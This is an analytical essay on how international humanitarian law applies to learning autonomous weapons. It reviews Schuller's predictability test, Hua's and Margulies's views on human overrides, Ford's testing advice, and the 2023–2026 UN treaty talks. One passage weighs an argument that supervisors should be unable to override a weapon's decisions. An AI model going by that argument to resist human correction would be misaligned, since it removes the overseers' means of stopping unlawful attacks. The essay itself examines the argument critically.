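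If a weapon is predictable enough only under tight limits, Schuller's test requires those limits, even if they make the weapon much less useful. That loss of usefulness is not a legal reason to relax the rule. A military that finds the restricted weapon useless can choose a different one.

The conflict is also smaller for some weapons than Schuller's concession suggests, because only legally relevant behaviour has to be predictable. The submarine can surprise the enemy with its speed, depth and route while its owners still know what it will attack. The conflict remains for Surrender Bot, because its advantage comes from finding unexpected ways to use its laser on people, and its owners must be able to foresee those uses.

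### A predictable error rate can still be too high

Numerical goals do not remove the need for judgment even in the submarine's case. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a submarine hunter meets 1,000 underwater contacts, of which 20 are enemy submarines. Extensive tests have shown that it attacks 95 per cent of enemy submarines and 1 per cent of everything else:

- Correct attacks: 0.95 × 20 = 19
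- Mistaken attacks: 0.01 × 980 = 9.8, or about 10

The system treats almost 99 per cent of its contacts correctly, but about a third of its attacks hit the wrong target. The navy could predict this result because it knew both rates before launch. Whether the navy may launch the system depends on what the wrong targets are likely to be, how many people the attacks might kill and whether the navy could feasibly use a more accurate weapon.

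The result also depends on where the navy sends the system. If 200 of the 1,000 contacts were enemy submarines and the two rates stayed the same, the system would make 190 correct attacks and 8 mistaken ones, so only about 4 per cent of its attacks would be mistakes. The cutoff Schuller describes could prevent the worse outcome if the system's percentage correctly accounted for how rare enemy submarines were in those waters. Otherwise, a percentage that was accurate in one sea could be badly wrong in another.

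A stricter setting would reduce mistaken attacks but miss more enemy submarines. Suppose the system now attacked 80 per cent of enemy submarines and 0.1 per cent of other contacts. In the original waters, it would make 16 correct attacks and about one mistaken one, but it would miss four enemy submarines instead of one. Schuller gives no figure for the standard. He says policymakers and lawyers must decide together what is objectively reasonable.

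## How have legal scholars received the article?

The fullest response to Schuller is a largely favourable article by Shin-Shin Hua in the *Georgetown Journal of International Law* (volume 51). Hua asks whether the duty of constant care requires a minimum level of human control over a learning weapon, finds the law unclear, and compares three proposed standards. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes want a human legal judgment on every attack. Peter Margulies, an American law professor, wants a human able to step in at any time. Schuller requires neither, and Hua prefers his standard because it moves from "control as human intervention" to "control as predictability".

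The endorsement is a little odd, because Hua also repeats a description of machine-learning systems as "by definition, unpredictable". If everything these systems do were unpredictable, no learning weapon could pass Schuller's test, and adopting the test would amount to banning them. Hua must mean that we can't predict a weapon's individual choices but can predict whether they will be lawful.

### Margulies and the override

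Margulies calls his standard "dynamic diligence". According to Hua, he first devised it as a form of superior responsibility that treats the weapon as a subordinate. The weapon must prompt human review in riskier settings, such as a city with civilians, and humans must be able to override its learning software at any time. They don't have to use the override if the weapon can do the job at least as well without them.

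Margulies gives two reasons for not insisting on human approval of each attack. Approval may not be feasible when the weapon has to react quickly. It may also fail to protect civilians, since anger, fear and faulty reasoning distort human judgment. He says it is an empirical question whether human input is a precaution or an added risk. Hua prefers the second reason and thinks it also undermines the case for the override that Margulies wants to keep.

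In Hua's example, a learning weapon plans to strike target X, which will kill ten civilians. The supervisor finds the plan strange and orders a strike on target Y instead, because the situation looks like a familiar one in which Y would be the lawful choice. But some of the facts differ, and more than ten civilians die. (The printed text has Y killing "less than ten", which must be a slip, because the example only works if Y kills more.) Hua concludes that the duty of constant care would require that the supervisor be unable to intervene.

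The conclusion follows only because the example assumes that the machine is right. If the weapon had mistaken a hospital for a barracks, the same override would have saved the patients. Whether overrides do more good than harm depends on how often each kind of case occurs and how many people die in it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weapon picks the wrong target in 2 of every 100 strikes. Its supervisor catches one of the two mistakes but also overrules 5 of the 98 sound decisions. The overrides look harmful if we count only decisions, since five were wrong and one was right. But if the mistake would have killed 50 civilians and each wrong override kills 5 more people than the original plan, the overrides prevent 50 deaths and cause 25. Margulies's remark about an empirical question is therefore a better guide than Hua's example, and it doesn't support a general rule for or against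 overrides.

The supervisor in the example also cancels one strike and orders another, and only the second action kills anyone. Engineers could let a supervisor abort an attack without letting them choose a new target. This would prevent the bad outcome in the example, though the force might miss a military opportunity.

An abort control also has a legal purpose, because attackers must call off an attack when it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. Ford gives the example of a cruise missile with a video feed and a means of aborting, whose operator would have to watch the feed and abort if the balance between civilian harm and military advantage changed significantly. If a force removed the control so that its supervisors could not make mistakes with it, the force would also lose its means of carrying out this duty.

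Ford interprets the duty of constant care more strictly than either Hua or Schuller. He reads "constant" as ruling out a one-time effort, so a force could not take care only when deploying a weapon and then ignore it "as it loiters for months". This reading is a problem for Schuller's submarine, but Ford would let the weapon itself carry out the continuing precautions if its commander were reasonably certain that it could.

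### Too little help for developers

Hua's first criticism is that Schuller says what result a weapon must achieve but offers "scant practical guidance" on how to achieve it. He writes that programming alone can be a lawful form of control, but Schuller doesn't tell developers how much testing is enough, or under what conditions.

Ford's advice on weapons reviews is an example of more practical guidance. He wants lawyers to review a weapon when it moves from research to development, before it is deployed, and periodically after that, using reports on how it is working. The review should specify the circumstances in which the approval holds. It should also establish whether the weapon learns in the field and whether every copy has had the same training.

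Ford uses examples to show why such details matter. A system trained only on pictures of tanks in woods may treat trees as a feature of tanks, and so miss tanks in a desert. Ford also imagines a test in which the Harpy, an Israeli unmanned aircraft that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then crashes into it, tells military from civilian objects 98 per cent of the time in dry, sunny weather. Reviewers would still not know how it performs at night or in fog.

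The criticism is fair, but it applies to Hua as well, whose own additions come down to one testing procedure and one programming goal.

### The operator as a source of surprise

The testing procedure addresses Hua's second criticism. Schuller looks for unpredictability in how a learning weapon interacts with a complicated battlefield. Hua says he overlooks that, when a human shares control, the outcome also depends on what that person does.

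People with automation bias trust a system despite signs that it is failing. Hua expects learning systems to make this bias worse, because a supervisor who knows that the software is sophisticated but cannot follow its reasoning has little basis for objecting. Hua calls the opposite error "reverse automation bias." The supervisor in the override example makes this error by intervening because a sound decision looks peculiar.

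Hua draws a comparison with self-driving cars. At one level of automation, the driver watches the road and decides when to take over. At the next, the car monitors the traffic and signals when the driver must take over. Margulies's standard combines both arrangements, since the human may intervene at any time and the weapon must also signal when it needs human help. The second safeguard fails if the weapon does not detect that it has entered a city, because it will not signal for anyone to review its attacks there.

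Hua's remedy is to train and test each weapon with different operators and in different terrain, weather and mixtures of soldiers and civilians. This is sensible but expensive, because twenty battlefield scenarios and fifteen operators would require 300 tests even if each combination were tested only once.

Ford addressed some of the same questions in 2017. He argues that a person can control a weapon only with the skill to operate it and an interface that works. He supports the first condition with a RAND Corporation study of the Patriot air-defence system, in which soldiers' scores on standardised tests consistently affected the outcome of air battles. He supports the second with a Pentagon advisory board's account of aviation accidents in the 1990s, in which a crew might be trying to stay on course for landing while the flight computer was executing a go-around.

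Schuller could accept this criticism without changing his test. The test is whether humans can reasonably predict that a weapon's use will be lawful, and the operator is part of that use. The criticism has little bearing on his submarine, which nobody supervises after launch, and matters most for weapons that have a supervisor. A system that is predictable when it works alone could become unpredictable in the hands of a badly trained crew, so adding a human does not automatically make a weapon easier to approve.

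### Reasonable or optimal

In the third and most ambitious criticism, Hua accepts reasonable predictability as a minimum but wants the law to require "optimal predictability" wherever feasible. A force would then have to program its weapon to seek the course of action most likely to comply with the law, even if a course less likely to comply would still meet the minimum.

Schuller argued that states would accept no standard stricter than reasonableness, which "has balanced the competing interests of IHL for quite some time". Hua replies that the stricter standard is already part of the law. Military necessity permits only the harm needed to achieve a legitimate military purpose, so avoidable harm is unlawful even when the weapon's general record is acceptable.

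Hua relies on a dissenting opinion in the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons for the claim that such fundamental principles shape the whole body of law. A dissent is weak authority, and the precautions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which Hua also cites, are a better basis. They require attackers to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, as far as feasible. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least.

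Suppose a weapon could delay an enemy column equally well by destroying a bridge or a rail junction, and that attacking the bridge has a 95 per cent chance of being lawful and attacking the junction a 99 per cent chance (the figures are invented). If 95 per cent is reasonable, Schuller's test permits either attack. Hua would require the weapon to attack the junction, and Article 57 very probably would too in a case like this. Schuller's prediction about what states will accept does not answer this objection, because most states have already accepted Article 57.

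Hua thinks machines change what the law requires because they change what is feasible. A commander under fire cannot compare every possible attack, and the law doesn't require it. A computer can go much further. It can multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each course of action, and select the course with the highest total, a method Schuller describes on page 411. Hua argues that since many learning systems already work this way, programming one to seek the most lawful option would require almost nothing extra.

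That seems far too optimistic. The calculation is easy once someone has assigned values to the outcomes, but people applying proportionality disagree about those values. Hua agrees with Margulies that a system should in theory be able to give coherent answers about the law of war, and cites one that did so for some questions in bioethics, but that is weak evidence for the claim.

The standard also needs a limit that Hua does not supply. A weapon designed only to maximize its chance of compliance would never fire, because not firing breaks no rule about targets. So the goal must be the most lawful way of achieving some military result. If the bridge were worth much more to the attacker than the junction, somebody would have to decide how much of that advantage to give up to raise the chance of compliance by four percentage points, and "where feasible" provides no basis for that decision.

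"Optimal predictability" is also a misleading name, because Hua wants to maximise the chance that the weapon complies with the law, not people's ability to foresee what it will do. These aims can conflict. Hua admires the Go program AlphaGo Zero because it found moves that human players would not have considered. A weapon that found equally original ways to spare civilians might be more lawful but harder to predict. Under Schuller's minimum, its owners could still use those methods only if they had good grounds to expect them to be lawful.

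### Beyond Hua

Other scholars appear to have engaged little with the article. Hua agrees with Schuller that a human need not approve each attack, and mostly criticizes him for not going far enough. Someone who thinks the law requires that approval would challenge the article more.

Similar arguments in other scholars' work are not evidence that Schuller influenced them. Ford requires a commander to be "reasonably certain" that a weapon will comply with the law, which is close to Schuller's test. But Ford cites a 2009 book by William Boothby for the point that advance programming can satisfy the duty of precaution, so that idea was in circulation before Schuller developed it.

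Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), also published in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, attacks the idea that these weapons are unacceptable because they are not human. Heller's targets include critics who say that machines will never comply with the law because they lack human understanding and compassion. Schuller's position is compatible with that attack but has a different basis, since he thinks the law requires a human decision.

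### Washington and Geneva

American policy does not require a human to approve each attack. In 2016 the US delegation to the UN talks explained why it preferred the 2012 directive's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", to "meaningful human control". In a statement quoted by Ford, the delegation said that the relationship between human and machine covers a weapon's whole development and use and "is not limited to the moment of a decision to engage a target". Britain also disliked "meaningful human control" and proposed an "intelligent partnership" between people and computers. The American explanation resembles Schuller's argument, but it came a year before his article.

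The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 and kept the phrase. The new version also calls for new testing when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, which directly affects weapons that learn in the field. Disagreement over the basic terms has continued. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the department's push to put AI into weapons had shown a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and that its definitions needed an update.

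Governments at the UN have not settled the matter either. In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and began developing a draft in 2024. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 supporters.

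The parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. There, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged them to act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that most states present wanted a mandate for a binding treaty, but the push failed because the convention works by consensus among its 128 parties and an all-night session did not overcome Russia's objections.

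On 21 November, the conference settled for a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will continue until 2028.
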